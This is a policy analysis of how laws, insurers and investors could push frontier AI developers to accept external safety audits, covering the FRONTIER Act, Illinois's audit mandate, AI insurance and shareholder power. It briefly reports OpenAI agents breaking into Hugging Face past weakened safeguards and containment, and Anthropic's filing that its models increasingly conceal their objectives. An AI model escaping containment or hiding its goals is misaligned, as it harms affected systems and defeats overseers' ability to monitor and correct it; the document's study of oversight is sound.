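On June 4, 2026, Reps. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft of the Great American AI Act. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reports that the draft would have required audits of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind twice a year. It would also have blocked state laws on AI development for three years. House Democrats rejected the draft within hours. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year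 preemption of state laws* (2026) quotes a safety group's complaint that it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

Obernolte then took the provisions on frontier models out of that draft and introduced them on July 23 as a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925). Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) reports five original cosponsors, including Trahan.

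The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would impose lighter duties, such as reporting serious incidents, on every company that trains a frontier model, and would require outside review only for two tiers of larger developers. "Very large" developers would need both an annual audit and continuing assessment by an IVO licensed by the Commerce Department.

| | Illinois audit | FRONTIER Act audit | FRONTIER Act IVO assessment |
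|---|---|---|---|
| Developers covered | More than $500 million in revenue in the previous year | Over three years, more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion spent on AI development | Over three years, more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion spent on AI development |
| What the reviewer decides | Whether the developer met its duties, including following its own framework | Whether the developer followed its own framework | Whether the framework and the company's practices are adequate |
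| Timing | Yearly from 2028 | Yearly, starting within a year of enactment | Continuous, with a report at least every six months |
| Access | Necessary materials | Necessary materials, records, staff and systems | Necessary materials, records, staff and systems |
| What the government receives | A redacted report | The redacted report and an unredacted copy | The full report, at the same time as the developer |
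| Maximum penalty for refusing | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million a day | $1 million a day |

The daily penalty would have far more effect on a reluctant company. The riskier developer in the example would have needed another $24 million in incentives to agree to an audit. It would owe more than that in penalties after 25 days, and a court could also order it to comply.

The FRONTIER Act also does more to prevent vague promises. The Commerce Department would set minimum requirements for every framework and review them each year. For the largest developers, an IVO would judge whether the framework was good enough and recommend corrections. The developer would have 14 days to say what it planned to do about them, and the IVO would then have a week to state whether the plan was adequate.

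The bill's definition of "adequate" is a weak point. Safeguards are acceptable if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Suppose a model has a 1% chance of causing $1 trillion in damage, an expected loss of $10 billion. An IVO that valued the model's benefits at $100 billion could approve it without requiring more safeguards. The company's revenue forecasts might support such an estimate, while the probability of a catastrophe would be mostly guesswork.

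If an IVO found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to tell the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours. The Secretary could then suspend the model's development, release or internal use. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one 90 days, with renewals possible. Violations would cost up to $10 million a day, and anyone who willfully broke an order could go to prison for up to 10 years.

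Along with these powers, the bill includes limits on the government that developers may want. It would make such orders the only way for the executive branch, including the president, to restrict a frontier model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk. The Secretary would have to explain each order, and a developer could challenge a final order in court. The administration has already made Anthropic suspend access to one model, so a developer might accept regular audits in return for limits on sudden government action.

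The July text would also override state requirements on transparency, outside audits and incident reporting for frontier models, by barring states from adopting or enforcing such rules if they impose "new substantive obligations" on developers. The word "new" leaves some doubt about whether the clause covers laws already passed, but Illinois's audit requirement is the kind of rule it describes. If the clause did displace that requirement, companies could have no audit duty for up to a year, because the federal one would start later.

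### Where the bills stand

The FRONTIER Act has moved slowly. *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026) reports that in late August Rep. Suhas Subramanyam was still pressing for a committee to take up the bill in September. After OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, he also wanted to add language on containing models. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that none of the committee-approved AI bills had reached the House floor by September 17.

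*Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a draft Senate bill that would have required AI companies to take reasonable care, allowed the government to block unsafe models, and overridden state AI laws. The bipartisan talks had stalled by September 29, according to *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026).

That day, while the White House hosted the signing of its Accord, Sen. Mark Warner tried to pass a separate bill for mandatory reviews, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act. He asked for unanimous consent, which any one senator can block, and Sen. Ted Cruz objected (Belmore, 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*), so the attempt doesn't show how a majority would have voted. Warner promised to keep pushing the bill.

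By December 4 Trahan had released a revised FRONTIER Act, which Obernolte had not joined. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares it with two newer proposals. Sen. Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require government approval before a company released an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, a draft by two House Democrats and a Republican, would place government evaluators inside the companies to test models before even internal use. Most of the draft's measures would not take effect for 18 months. None of the three bills would override stronger state laws, so Illinois's audit requirement would remain in force.

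All of these bills lapse if Congress doesn't pass them before its term ends in early January. Hashim and colleagues expect Democrats to control the next Congress, which improves the chances of a bill without preemption. But Trump opposes federal AI legislation and could veto it. For now, Illinois has the only audit mandate that developers can plan for.

### Why OpenAI and Anthropic support mandates

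Both companies could support the Illinois bill without changing their practices much. They already accepted outside reviews, published safety frameworks and had to meet similar disclosure rules in California and New York. Their support is therefore weak evidence of how much either worries about a catastrophe.

Anthropic and OpenAI may also support the bill because it extends the burden of review to their competitors. Both companies spend staff time on reviewers and risk embarrassing findings, while xAI has stayed out of METR's pilot. From 2028 xAI will have to hire an auditor too. This explanation fits both companies and assumes only ordinary competitive motives.

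The wish for a single national rule does less to explain why some developers supported the Illinois law. The audit requirement was the main difference between that law and those of California and New York, so a company that cared only about uniformity would have opposed it. Illinois did copy much of its law from those two states, and it will accept compliance with a federal law instead if that law requires equivalent audits. Supporters may have expected a demanding state law to push Congress to act.

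The desire for uniform rules better explains why OpenAI has endorsed parts of the federal FRONTIER Act. In its 2023 comments to NTIA, the company had favored voluntary commitments on testing. The July version of the bill would have given it a single set of rules in place of a growing number of state laws. The revised version leaves states free to demand more, so if OpenAI supports the audits in that version, it must have had other reasons as well.

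Anthropic has the better claim to sincere concern, because it recommended mandatory adversarial testing in 2023, well before Illinois acted. Amodei's November 2026 essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, goes much further. It proposes legislation that would require risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside the companies, and would let the government block risky training. Amodei opposes a general pause, but under the proposal a developer would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

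Competition alone doesn't easily explain these proposals. A company that had just built the strongest model would have the most to lose from waiting to use it. But if every developer had to wait, the leader might face less risk of a rival overtaking it, so the proposals could serve both Anthropic's interests and its stated beliefs.

### The charge of regulatory capture

Axios reported in December that Trump's adviser David Sacks called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry shapes regulation to benefit itself. People who make this argument usually say that large companies welcome expensive rules because small ones can't afford them.

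The audit laws give that argument little support. A company just above Illinois's threshold has just over $500 million in annual revenue, and Brundage and colleagues estimate that an AAL-1 audit would cost it roughly 0.1% of that. Smaller companies are exempt from the audit, which slightly favors them over their large rivals.

The federal threshold is harder on a new company. A developer with $60 million in revenue would need an annual audit if it had spent $1 billion on AI over the same three years. Even a $1 million audit each year would add only 0.3% to that spending, but the work would take time from a small staff.

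Sacks's objection is stronger against rules that delay a product. A startup with one model could run out of money while it waited months for approval, but Google could rely on revenue from its other businesses. The MONITOR Act's approval requirement would need exemptions or firm deadlines to avoid this problem.

Large developers could also benefit from rules that require too little. Illinois lets a company write its own standard, choose its own auditor and redact the report. A company could pass and present itself as audited without having improved anything. These terms are a better reason to be suspicious of large developers' support than the cost to small firms, whether or not developers sought them.

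The trade group TechNet opposed California's SB 813 partly because its terms were vague, and the Illinois law is open to a similar complaint. It requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards", a phrase from financial auditing, but nobody has yet written comparable standards for frontier AI. Two honest auditors could therefore disagree about whether the same company had "substantially complied". A developer can avoid much of this uncertainty by writing a precise framework, but it would then give up the vagueness that protects it from penalties.

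Levi and colleagues note that the Trump administration strongly opposes any state law that regulates AI developers. A company would waste effort if ten states each required a separate audit with slightly different rules, but states could prevent this by accepting one another's audit reports. So far only Illinois requires an audit, so the current duplication is mostly in disclosure.

### Whether enough qualified auditors exist

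Few companies will need an audit, so the number of reviewers required is small. Suppose seven developers qualify: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI. If each audit took six people four months, as Apollo Research's pilot at OpenAI does, all seven would occupy about 14 people full time. Continuous assessment under the FRONTIER Act would take 42 people if each company needed a team of six, the size of METR's at Anthropic.

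These specialists are scarce, however, and the White House Accord, the EU Code and Connecticut's pilot will need them too. Many also have ties to the industry, which can conflict with independence rules.

Illinois has eased the shortage of auditors by narrowing the audit to whether staff followed written rules, which is close to what security assessors and accounting firms already check. The law requires auditors to have experience employing or contracting with experts in frontier model safety, so a large firm can bring in a few specialists for the technical parts. By 2028 there should be enough auditors for this work, although some may know little about how models misbehave.

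Unlike the EU Code, Illinois makes no exception for a developer that searches for an outside reviewer and finds none. This gives developers a reason to help auditors get started, for instance by paying for trial audits in 2027. But a developer in a hurry could also settle for the first firm that meets the minimum requirements.

Judging whether safeguards are adequate takes much rarer skills, and the FRONTIER Act allows for this scarcity. Its IVO requirement would take effect up to a year after the Commerce Department licensed the first IVO with room for a client. Licensing a single small IVO could therefore start the waiting period for every very large developer, even if that IVO could serve only one. IVOs could hire subcontractors, and the Government Accountability Office, which investigates for Congress, would report every year on whether there were enough IVOs.

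The bill also protects licensed IVOs from nearly all lawsuits over catastrophes involving models they assessed. That should attract nonprofits that couldn't afford to defend themselves in court. But a careless IVO would have little to fear except losing its license, and the Commerce Department might hesitate to revoke the license if no other IVO could take over the work.

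## Insurers

An insurer that covers a developer pays when the developer's models cause harm, so it loses money if it underestimates the risk. An auditor that makes the same mistake may lose only its reputation or license. Insurers therefore have a commercial reason to examine a developer closely, and a developer that wants coverage has a reason to let them. In practice, however, many insurers have excluded AI from their policies.

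### From inspection to premium

Underwriting means deciding whether to insure someone and at what price. Suppose a developer wants $300 million of cover against claims that its models injured people or damaged property. The insurer asks for test results and safety documents, and may hire specialists to examine the models. It estimates how often claims will arise and how large they will be, then sets the premium.

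The insurer can also set conditions, such as requiring the developer to monitor every AI agent it uses internally, and can make the developer pay the first $10 million of any claim. If the inspection uncovers a serious fault, the insurer can demand a repair, charge more or refuse coverage. It usually reconsiders the terms every year, and it can refuse to pay a claim if the developer broke the conditions.

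In an essay for AI Frontiers, University of Houston law professor Gabriel Weil recounts that fire insurers, who lost money when buildings burned, backed the creation of Underwriters Laboratories in 1894 to test electrical products. Manufacturers now pay for its tests. Weil thinks this still works because the people who buy a toaster are usually the ones it might burn, so they want an honest test. A frontier model can harm people who never bought it, so its customers have less reason to insist on rigorous testing.

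Insurance can also make a company less careful, because someone else will pay for its mistakes. Trout (2025) argues in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* that insurance reduces harm only when insurers' efforts to prevent losses outweigh this effect. Trout works for the AI Underwriting Company, which sells AI insurance but did not fund the article. One study Trout cites found that safer drivers were more likely to let their insurer monitor them in return for a possible discount, and that they became 30% safer still once monitored.

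### When a discount pays for a review

Suppose an insurer cuts premiums by 20% for any developer that accepts a full external review. According to Trout, insurance against errors in technology products typically costs 0.3% to 3% of the policy's limit (the most it will pay). Insurers told Trout they might charge 6% to 10% for catastrophic AI risks. The rates in the table are assumptions within those ranges.

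| Policy limit | Rate | Annual premium | Discount | What the discount would cover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $300 million | 1% | $3 million | $0.6 million | The fee for an AAL-1 audit |
| $300 million | 8% | $24 million | $4.8 million | The fee for an AAL-2 audit, but not a costly delay |
| $2 billion | 8% | $160 million | $32 million | A full review, including delay and the risk of a damaging finding |

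The developer in the earlier invented example needed another $10 million to prefer a full review to none, and more than $20 million to prefer it to a shallow one. Only the discount on the $2 billion policy is large enough, and even then the developer wouldn't choose a full review if a shallow one earned the same discount.

An insurer's refusal to cover a developer can matter more than a discount on premiums. Trout describes general liability and cyber policies as practically a prerequisite for selling AI to large businesses. A developer that couldn't get them might lose contracts worth far more than the premium.

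### What underwriting needs

Underwriting leads to review only if the developer expects to pay for harm and the insurer can estimate the losses. The developer must also be unable to insure itself cheaply, and the insurer must keep enough of the risk to care about it. These conditions hold only partly for frontier developers.

Weil and Arnold (2025) warn in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* that insurance probably won't work without liability. Developers face expensive lawsuits, but some of the largest are over copyright, and testing whether a model can help a hacker doesn't reduce those. Such testing could help prevent cyberattacks, but lawsuits over cyberattacks are harder to win.

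Insurers also care about liability, and reducing it doesn't always reduce harm. Trout cites research finding that cyber insurers hired lawyers who concealed damaging information. An insurer might likewise advise a developer to avoid a written safety review because a plaintiff could obtain it. Strict liability, under which a company pays for harm even if it was careful, would weaken this motive because the company would gain less by hiding evidence of carelessness.

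Estimating losses is hard because insurers normally rely on past claims, and frontier models have produced few relevant ones. Fortune (2026) points out that insurers have no trusted outside basis for judging catastrophic AI risks. External review may therefore have to come before insurance. METR's reports on Anthropic, for example, could give underwriters evidence they would struggle to collect themselves. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) suggests that insurers use performance tests of AI systems, much as cyber insurers can use simulated break-ins.

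The largest companies can insure themselves. Trout estimates that commercial insurers could cover at most about $20 billion for one company, and Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft could each pay that much themselves. Such companies often own a captive, a subsidiary that insures only its parent, and a captive has little reason to demand that outsiders examine its parent. When Trout wrote, a $20 billion judgment could plausibly have bankrupted many AI startups, and perhaps OpenAI. Anthropic's annualized revenue has since risen from about $2 billion to at least $14 billion, so it can bear more of its own risk.

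An insurer may bear little of the risk that concerns safety reviewers, even if it sells a policy. Trout considers it almost certain that existing policies exclude warlike acts, nuclear or radiological harm, and failures of critical infrastructure. An insurer that will never pay for an attack on the power grid gains nothing by checking whether a model could help with one. Insurers can also pass losses on to reinsurers (companies that insure insurers), which then have more reason to inspect than the original insurers do.

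### Insurance for businesses that use AI

Most new activity in the insurance market concerns businesses that use AI, such as a bank with a customer service chatbot. Older policies often covered AI losses without mentioning AI. A cyber policy, for instance, could pay for a data breach that involved an AI system. Insurers call this silent cover, and many want to end it.

Tech Policy Press reports that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley sought government permission to limit their liability for mistakes by chatbots and AI agents. Mosaic, another insurer, called the technology too much of a "black box".

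In January 2026 Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for US insurers, introduced an optional exclusion for general liability policies. According to Big “I”'s *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*, it removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury" (which includes defamation) arising out of generative AI, meaning any system that learns from data and can create content or responses. A frontier developer with this exclusion would lose cover for nearly everything it sells, whereas a bank would lose cover for one tool.

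A Verisk vice president who helped write the wording didn't know how many insurers use it, according to *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Insurance Journal, 2026). *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered* (Rosanes, 2026) reported in September that most insurers' policies still didn't mention AI. By November, exclusions were spreading through general and professional liability policies, according to *Why your clients probably aren't covered for AI* (Lucas, 2026).

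A blanket exclusion doesn't encourage companies to consent to a safety review, because passing one can't restore their cover. Insurers would create an incentive if they dropped the exclusion for companies whose systems had passed a review.

Some newer policies come closer to this. The AI Underwriting Company links its insurance to AIUC-1, a standard it publishes for AI agents. Harbor, a startup that raised $10 million in October, plans to monitor a client's agents, block dangerous actions and insure the remaining risk, according to Insurance Business' *AI exclusions are spreading* (2026). Testudo sells cover for harm from generative AI, and Munich Re has insured the performance of AI models since 2018.

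Insurers of companies that use AI models have reason to look mainly at how the client uses a model, for example whether an agent can send payments without approval. They have no right to inspect the developer's training runs or internal models, but they could put indirect pressure on developers by charging a client more if its AI supplier had no recent external review.

Many insurers don't yet look closely even at their own clients. In *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, nearly half of the underwriters surveyed at Lloyd's, the London insurance market, thought their policyholders managed AI risk adequately. But only one in five businesses reported a mature system for governing autonomous agents.

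### The developers' own cover

Much less is public about insurance for the developers themselves. In October 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had up to $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks. Another person told the newspaper that the figure was much lower, according to Insurance Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Eye Using Investor Funds to Settle AI Copyright Lawsuits* (2025). Kevin Kalinich of Aon, the broker OpenAI used, said insurers didn't have enough capacity to cover companies that provide models.

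OpenAI and Anthropic have instead considered or used their own money to cover claims. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Anthropic could use investor funds* reports that OpenAI was considering self-insurance funded from the roughly $60 billion it had raised, and that Anthropic was using internal funds toward a $1.5 billion copyright settlement. According to PYMNTS, OpenAI had also discussed setting up a captive, an insurance company that it would own. Even the higher estimate of OpenAI's existing cover would have covered only a fifth of Anthropic's settlement.

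Developers also act as insurers for their customers. In late 2023 Microsoft promised to protect users of its Copilot tools from copyright claims, and within months OpenAI, Adobe and others had made similar promises. Transformer's *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure*, an opinion piece by founders of an AI insurance business, presents these promises as evidence that offering cover can become necessary to compete. But the promises required no outside inspection, because each developer was guaranteeing its own product.

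None of these reports mentions an insurer demanding an external safety review. A developer that refused such a demand could probably pay a higher premium, accept an exclusion, or bear the risk itself.

### What cyber insurance achieved

Cyber insurance is a useful precedent because it also covers a fast-changing technical risk. Cyber insurers started with little data. Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff explain in an article for the Institute for Law & AI that companies historically didn't have to report most incidents other than breaches of personal data, and that many kept ransomware attacks quiet to protect their reputations and avoid lawsuits.

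Cyber insurers pushed clients to adopt some basic protections. They often required multi-factor authentication, which adds a second proof of identity to the password. Insurers can check for it fairly easily, and it helps almost every client. AI safety has few equivalents so far, though Trout suggests that insurers could require certain defenses against malicious instructions hidden in the text a model reads.

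There is less evidence of deeper scrutiny. Trout cites a 2021 empirical study by Shauhin Talesh and Bryan Cunningham of how insurers used big data and AI in cyber insurance. The technology was changing how insurers advertised, underwrote and priced policies, but its effect on their actual behavior seemed minimal and "largely symbolic". CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* adds that the cyber insurance market took about 20 years to mature and never built a way to verify clients' security well enough to discipline them.

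These findings describe what insurers did. They don't compare attacks on insured companies with attacks on similar uninsured ones, so they can't show how much underwriting improved security overall.

Cyber insurers' scrutiny may be weak in part because they can't lose very much on a single client. Most cyber policies have low limits or exclude various catastrophes. Trout reviews research on pollution in which insurance appeared to reduce rare, severe accidents such as oil spills and leaks from storage tanks. It did little to reduce frequent, minor pollution and sometimes made it worse.

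AI insurers may not be able to reuse the checklist from cyber insurance. Erin Kenneally told Hinton (2026), in *AI Exclusions Are Spreading. Most Companies Don’t Know They’ve Lost Cover*, that standard cyber controls didn't help in 92% of AI incidents. Kenneally's company wants to supply insurers with better evidence, so it benefits if they believe this claim.

### Proposals for mandatory insurance

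A developer that can pay its own losses, or expects to go bankrupt before paying them, has little reason to buy insurance voluntarily. Weil proposes requiring it. The government would set a minimum amount of cover and check that insurers could pay, and insurers would judge the developer's safety. Insurers could employ specialists or hire an outside evaluator, who would work for a client that loses money if the evaluation is wrong. This would avoid the conflict of interest that arises when developers hire their own evaluators.

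The policy would cover the whole developer, not a particular model, and would normally last a year. A new frontier training run, a decision to publish a model's weights, or abilities beyond those already tested would trigger another assessment. Insurers would charge more when they couldn't tell how dangerous a system was, so a developer could lower its premium by giving reviewers better access. Unlike a safe harbor, the insurance would leave the developer fully liable. Weil thinks Congress could add the requirement to the FRONTIER Act.

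Trout agrees that a mandate is necessary but argues that a badly designed one would achieve little, and contrasts two versions.

| | Broad mandate | Narrow mandate |
|---|---|---|
| Who must buy insurance | Many developers and businesses that use AI | A few developers at the frontier |
| Harms covered | Many kinds, including small, frequent accidents | Specific catastrophes, which insurers couldn't exclude |
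| Minimum cover | About $100 million | About $2 billion or more |
| Captives | Allowed | Barred |
| Probable scrutiny | Light, with insurers waiting for claims to teach them about the risk | Intensive, by one specialized insurer |

Trout prefers the narrow mandate because ordinary commercial pressure already gives developers a reason to fix faults that annoy customers, but much less reason to prevent rare disasters. Weil concentrates on harms that private insurers can afford to cover. The two approaches would produce different reviews, because an insurer worried about everyday claims would study released products, while one facing a $2 billion loss would have more reason to examine internal models and security.

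The $160 million premium in the earlier example would be about 1.1% of Anthropic's $14 billion annualized revenue. Finding an insurer to sell the policy would be harder than paying for it. Trout expects commercial insurers to balk at policies much above $500 million and would encourage developers to form a mutual, an insurer owned by its customers. If developers failed to agree on one, the government could force insurance companies to share the risk. *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk* (Trout, Kvist and Dattani, 2026) argues that a mutual would enforce standards, review incidents and pool safety research. Large US law firms already own mutuals (Oxford Law Blogs, 2025).

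Each member of a mutual insurer would have a reason to want the others examined, because it would help pay for their accidents. But the members would control the insurer examining them, and they might agree to keep its demands low. They would also have to trust the insurer with secrets that their rivals on its board would like to see.

### Losses beyond any insurer's capital

Weil cites an estimate that COVID-19 cost the United States $16 trillion. An AI catastrophe could cost as much, far more than the roughly $1.1 trillion of surplus capital that American property and casualty insurers hold together. An insurer that would go bankrupt in such a disaster has as little reason to charge for the risk as the developer has to prevent it. Weil accepts this and would keep public oversight for the most extreme risks.

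Weil's main reply is that the same precautions reduce both kinds of loss. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face got past weakened safeguards and poor containment, and similar failures could lead to much worse harm. This argument is convincing for theft and loss of control but less so for biological weapons, because a model that can explain how to make one may cause no insurable losses until someone uses that information.

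Other proposals would raise more money to cover catastrophic losses. Developers could share the cost of one another's catastrophes, as nuclear operators do under the Price-Anderson Act. Stetler (2025), in *Reinsuring AI*, combines compulsory private insurance with an industry pool for recurring losses and federal reinsurance for extreme ones. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* suggests catastrophe bonds, whose buyers earn regular payments from the developer but can lose their money if a defined disaster occurs. Buyers would want evidence of the developer's safety before investing. A government guarantee weakens scrutiny, because insurers have less reason to inspect developers when taxpayers will cover the losses. Trout (2024) would address this by charging developers a risk-based fee for each training run.

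### Thin data and competition on price

Insurers don't need exact probabilities to sell a policy. Weil points out that insurers covered satellites before any record of satellite losses existed. Trout finds that they have priced uncertain risks fairly well once they recognized them, but that the September 11 attacks and the long COVID-19 lockdowns caught them unprepared.

Insurance premiums give a developer a reason to accept external review only if they depend on the reviewer's findings. Schwarcz and Wolff expect AI premiums to depend heavily on things that are easy to verify, such as a company's size and industry. An insurer could stay profitable that way, but a developer would gain nothing by opening its models to inspection.

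Competition could also discourage inspection. Weil argues that an insurer that charges too little will lose money on claims. This is true for frequent losses, but claims for rare ones may take a long time to arrive. Suppose a developer has a 1% chance each year of causing a $1 billion loss. A fair annual premium is at least $10 million. An insurer that skips the inspection and charges $6 million a year has about a 90% chance of going ten years without a claim, and would collect $60 million. A careful competitor that charged $11 million a year to fund a proper review would probably lose the customer in the first year.

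A single specialized insurer wouldn't face this pressure. If several insurers compete, Weil would require them to disclose their risk assessments and hold them liable for false ones, and Trout would admit only those with high financial-strength ratings. A legislature could also require a minimum depth of inspection for every policy, so that no insurer could win customers by inspecting less thoroughly.

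## Investors and business customers

Investors and business customers can require external review before they invest in a developer or buy from it. Customers have already done this for data security, and most companies that sell online services to businesses now pay an outside auditor to check how they protect data. Investors have seldom demanded AI safety reviews, and at the leading developers they often have less power than the size of their investments would suggest.

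### Votes, funding terms and disclosure

Shareholders can vote on directors and submit proposals, and a new investor can attach conditions to its investment. Disclosure law also gives investors leverage. A company that sells shares to the public must describe its main risks in a prospectus, and investors can sue if the description is false.

An investor has the most leverage before it hands over the money. SoftBank led a 2025 funding round of up to $40 billion for OpenAI, but the round could have shrunk to $20 billion if OpenAI hadn't reorganized its business by the end of the year. An investor could similarly hold back part of its money until an agreed reviewer had examined the developer's models. No frontier developer has announced a large funding round with such a condition.

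### Shareholder proposals on AI

Shareholder proposals in the United States are usually advisory, so a board can ignore one even if a majority votes for it. Proposals on AI haven't come close to a majority. Average support for them at Alphabet (Google's parent company), Amazon and Meta fell from 21.4% in 2024 to 9.8% in 2025 and 7.6% in 2026, according to Glass Lewis' *A Look at 2026 Big Tech Shareholder Proposals* (2026). The table combines Glass Lewis' figures with one from PRI, an investor network.

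| Company | Request | Votes in favor |
|---|---|---|
| Alphabet | Independent assessment of how AI-driven advertising affects human rights | 14.3% in 2025 |
| Alphabet | Report on the risks of misusing outside data in AI | 12.4% in 2025, 12.3% in 2026 |
| Meta | The same report | 9.9% in 2025, 10.2% in 2026 |
| Alphabet | Make the board's audit committee formally responsible for AI | 3.7% in 2026 |
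| Amazon | Report on how AI and data centers affect its climate targets | 20.1% in 2025, 18.4% in 2026 |
| Amazon | Create a worker-oriented advisory council on AI | 0.001% in 2026 |

Another Alphabet proposal asked the board to commission a third-party assessment of how the company could limit AI-generated falsehoods (Open MIC's *AI and Misinformation*). Anima, an investor that supported it, told PRI that an independent assessment could reveal gaps in the company's current measures. But neither this proposal nor any in the table asked for outsiders to test models for catastrophic dangers.

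Founders' extra votes make support for shareholder proposals look lower than it is. Some shares at Alphabet and Meta carry ten votes each. As a result, the founders hold 52.9% of the votes at Alphabet and 60.8% at Meta, although they own less than a fifth of either company's economic value. *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* (2026) estimates that without the ten-vote shares, support for giving every share one vote would have been 96%, not 31%. If all of those shares also opposed the data proposal, the same adjustment would raise its support from 12.3% to about 38%, which is still too low to pass.

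Amazon and Microsoft give each share one vote, so founders' votes don't explain the results there. Microsoft's shareholders voted down several AI proposals in December 2025. Amazon can also keep some proposals off the ballot. In 2025, when the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) still reviewed such exclusions, four of the twelve proposals that Amazon sought to exclude reached a vote. The SEC stopped reviewing most exclusions for the 2026 season, and none of the seven proposals that Amazon sought to exclude reached a vote.

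Glass Lewis thinks investors are reluctant to overrule a board unless a proposal identifies a clear problem and a sensible solution. After an incident like the Hugging Face attack, a proposal for an outside review of one named model might meet that test better than a general proposal for AI oversight.

### Who controls Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI

Anthropic's shares have traded on Nasdaq since November 19, 2026. Anthropic (2026) announced that the offering closed the next day, with 1.127 billion shares sold at $83 each, for about $93.5 billion. The buyers got very little control. Vonk (2026), in *Anthropic goes public*, explains that the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose five trustees have no financial stake, elects four of the seven directors. A company owned by the seven founders elects the other three and holds 50.1% of all votes. Amazon and Google hold nonvoting shares. Ordinary shareholders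 can vote, but Anthropic warns that they generally can't affect the result. The founders lose their extra votes once fewer than three of them remain in their jointly owned company.

This structure lets Anthropic keep its reviewers even if investors want them gone, but it also prevents investors from forcing deeper review. The trust might not insist on deeper review either. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thinks the trust looks like a good governance body but not a safety body, and notes that the founders and employees together can overrule it.

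OpenAI filed confidential paperwork for a public offering on June 8, 2026, but said it hadn't decided on the timing and that some of its plans were probably easier to carry out as a private company (O'Brien, 2026, *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO*). The nonprofit OpenAI Foundation controls the business and appoints its directors. Under a 2025 agreement with state officials, the directors must consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' profits, when deciding on safety and security.

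Investors can have influence without votes. In November 2023, OpenAI's nonprofit board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. Microsoft, the company's largest investor, offered to hire Altman and any staff who followed, and most employees threatened to leave. Altman was back within five days. Investors used their influence here to reinstate him, but they could use the same kind of pressure to demand an external safety review.

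Shareholders have almost no way to press for external safety review at xAI, the developer that has most clearly stayed out of it. SpaceX, which owns xAI, applied in June 2026 to list its shares on Nasdaq. Under the planned bylaws, a shareholder could submit a proposal only after owning at least 3% of the voting stock for six months and asking investors with at least 67% of the votes to support it, according to the Council of Institutional Investors' *Corporate Governance Provisions in the Proposed Initial Public Offering* (2026). At a company worth $1 trillion, 3% of the shares would cost roughly $30 billion. The shareholder would also have to seek Elon Musk's support, because he held about 85% of the votes before the offering.

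### What prospectuses disclose about safety

Anthropic devoted 93 pages of its filing to risks, compared with 38 in SpaceX's (Ortutay, 2026, *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*). Anthropic warned that a serious incident at another developer could hurt its business, which gives its shareholders a reason to want rivals reviewed. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports the company's admission that its models have become better at concealing their objectives, and that it may therefore become less able to measure whether they are aligned.

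SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) acknowledges that the "Spicy" and "Unhinged" modes of its Grok products carry heightened risks, including explicit content and misinformation. It also acknowledges that regulators are investigating whether people used the company's AI to make sexualized images of children.

Two groups asked for more information about xAI. Guidelight AI Standards, a nonprofit founded by two former OpenAI employees, wrote that investors couldn't fully assess SpaceX's AI safety risks from the company's disclosures (Encode). A union-linked investor group complained to the SEC about omissions, but its concerns included staff departures and whether xAI's assets had lost value (Bloomberg Government's *SpaceX IPO Filing Draws Investor Scrutiny Over xAI Omissions*).

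Securities law requires a company to be truthful about important risks, but it doesn't require the company to let outsiders examine its models. A detailed warning can also protect the company by making it harder for investors to claim later that the company misled them. Anthropic could therefore disclose that its models may deceive it, without hiring anyone to check whether they do.

Disclosure may do more to preserve an existing review. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's filing as accepting embedded evaluators unilaterally, while making its other proposals for slowing development depend on the whole industry. If Anthropic later dismissed the evaluators, investors could ask whether it had misled them. They would have to show that the original statement was false or misleading, since a company may change its plans. Such a claim would be harder for SpaceX's investors to bring, because the company's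 planned bylaws restrict where they can sue and bar them from suing as a group.

The banks that sell a company's shares have a stronger reason to want outside checks. If a prospectus contains a serious falsehood, they may owe damages unless they investigated with reasonable care. They can rely more heavily on sections, such as the accounts, that a named expert has certified. A bank could ask a safety reviewer to certify a developer's claims in the same way, but the reviewer would then share the liability, which a small nonprofit could hardly afford.

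### Whether investors prefer speed or safety

Investors have good reasons to oppose a review that delays a product. Anthropic's revenue was $17.0 billion in the third quarter of 2026, nearly five times the rate it reported in February. At that rate, two weeks' revenue is about $2.6 billion. Shareholders also can't lose more than they invested. If a model caused $3 trillion of damage and bankrupted a developer worth $1.5 trillion, other people would bear at least half the loss.

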